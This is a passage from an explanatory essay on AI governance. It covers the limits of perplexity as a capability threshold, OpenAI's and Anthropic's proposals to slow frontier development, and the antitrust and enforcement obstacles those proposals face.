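A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. But companies divide text into pieces differently, which affects their scores. If one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 16, another model that gives the whole passage the same probability but splits it into 200 pieces has a perplexity of 4. Companies could correct for this by agreeing to measure per letter on the same secret text.

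Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Perplexity also does not measure ability relative to people. Researchers at the safety organisation Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict text better than humans do, although those models were far worse at most jobs.

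The plan gives no figure for the first threshold and leaves open who would enforce it and what part governments would play. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI's leaders were more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most capable projects, and they wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI. They admitted that they did not know how to design such a process.

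Critics also question whether companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone could protect the leader's position. This is a good reason to keep the companies from writing or enforcing the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong. A leader also gives something up when it delays, and Anthropic says it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

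AI companies could not easily agree among themselves to hold back their products, even if they wanted to, because such an agreement between competitors may break American antitrust law. A binding limit would probably need the government's permission or a new statute, and Trump has said he opposes new rules that might slow development.
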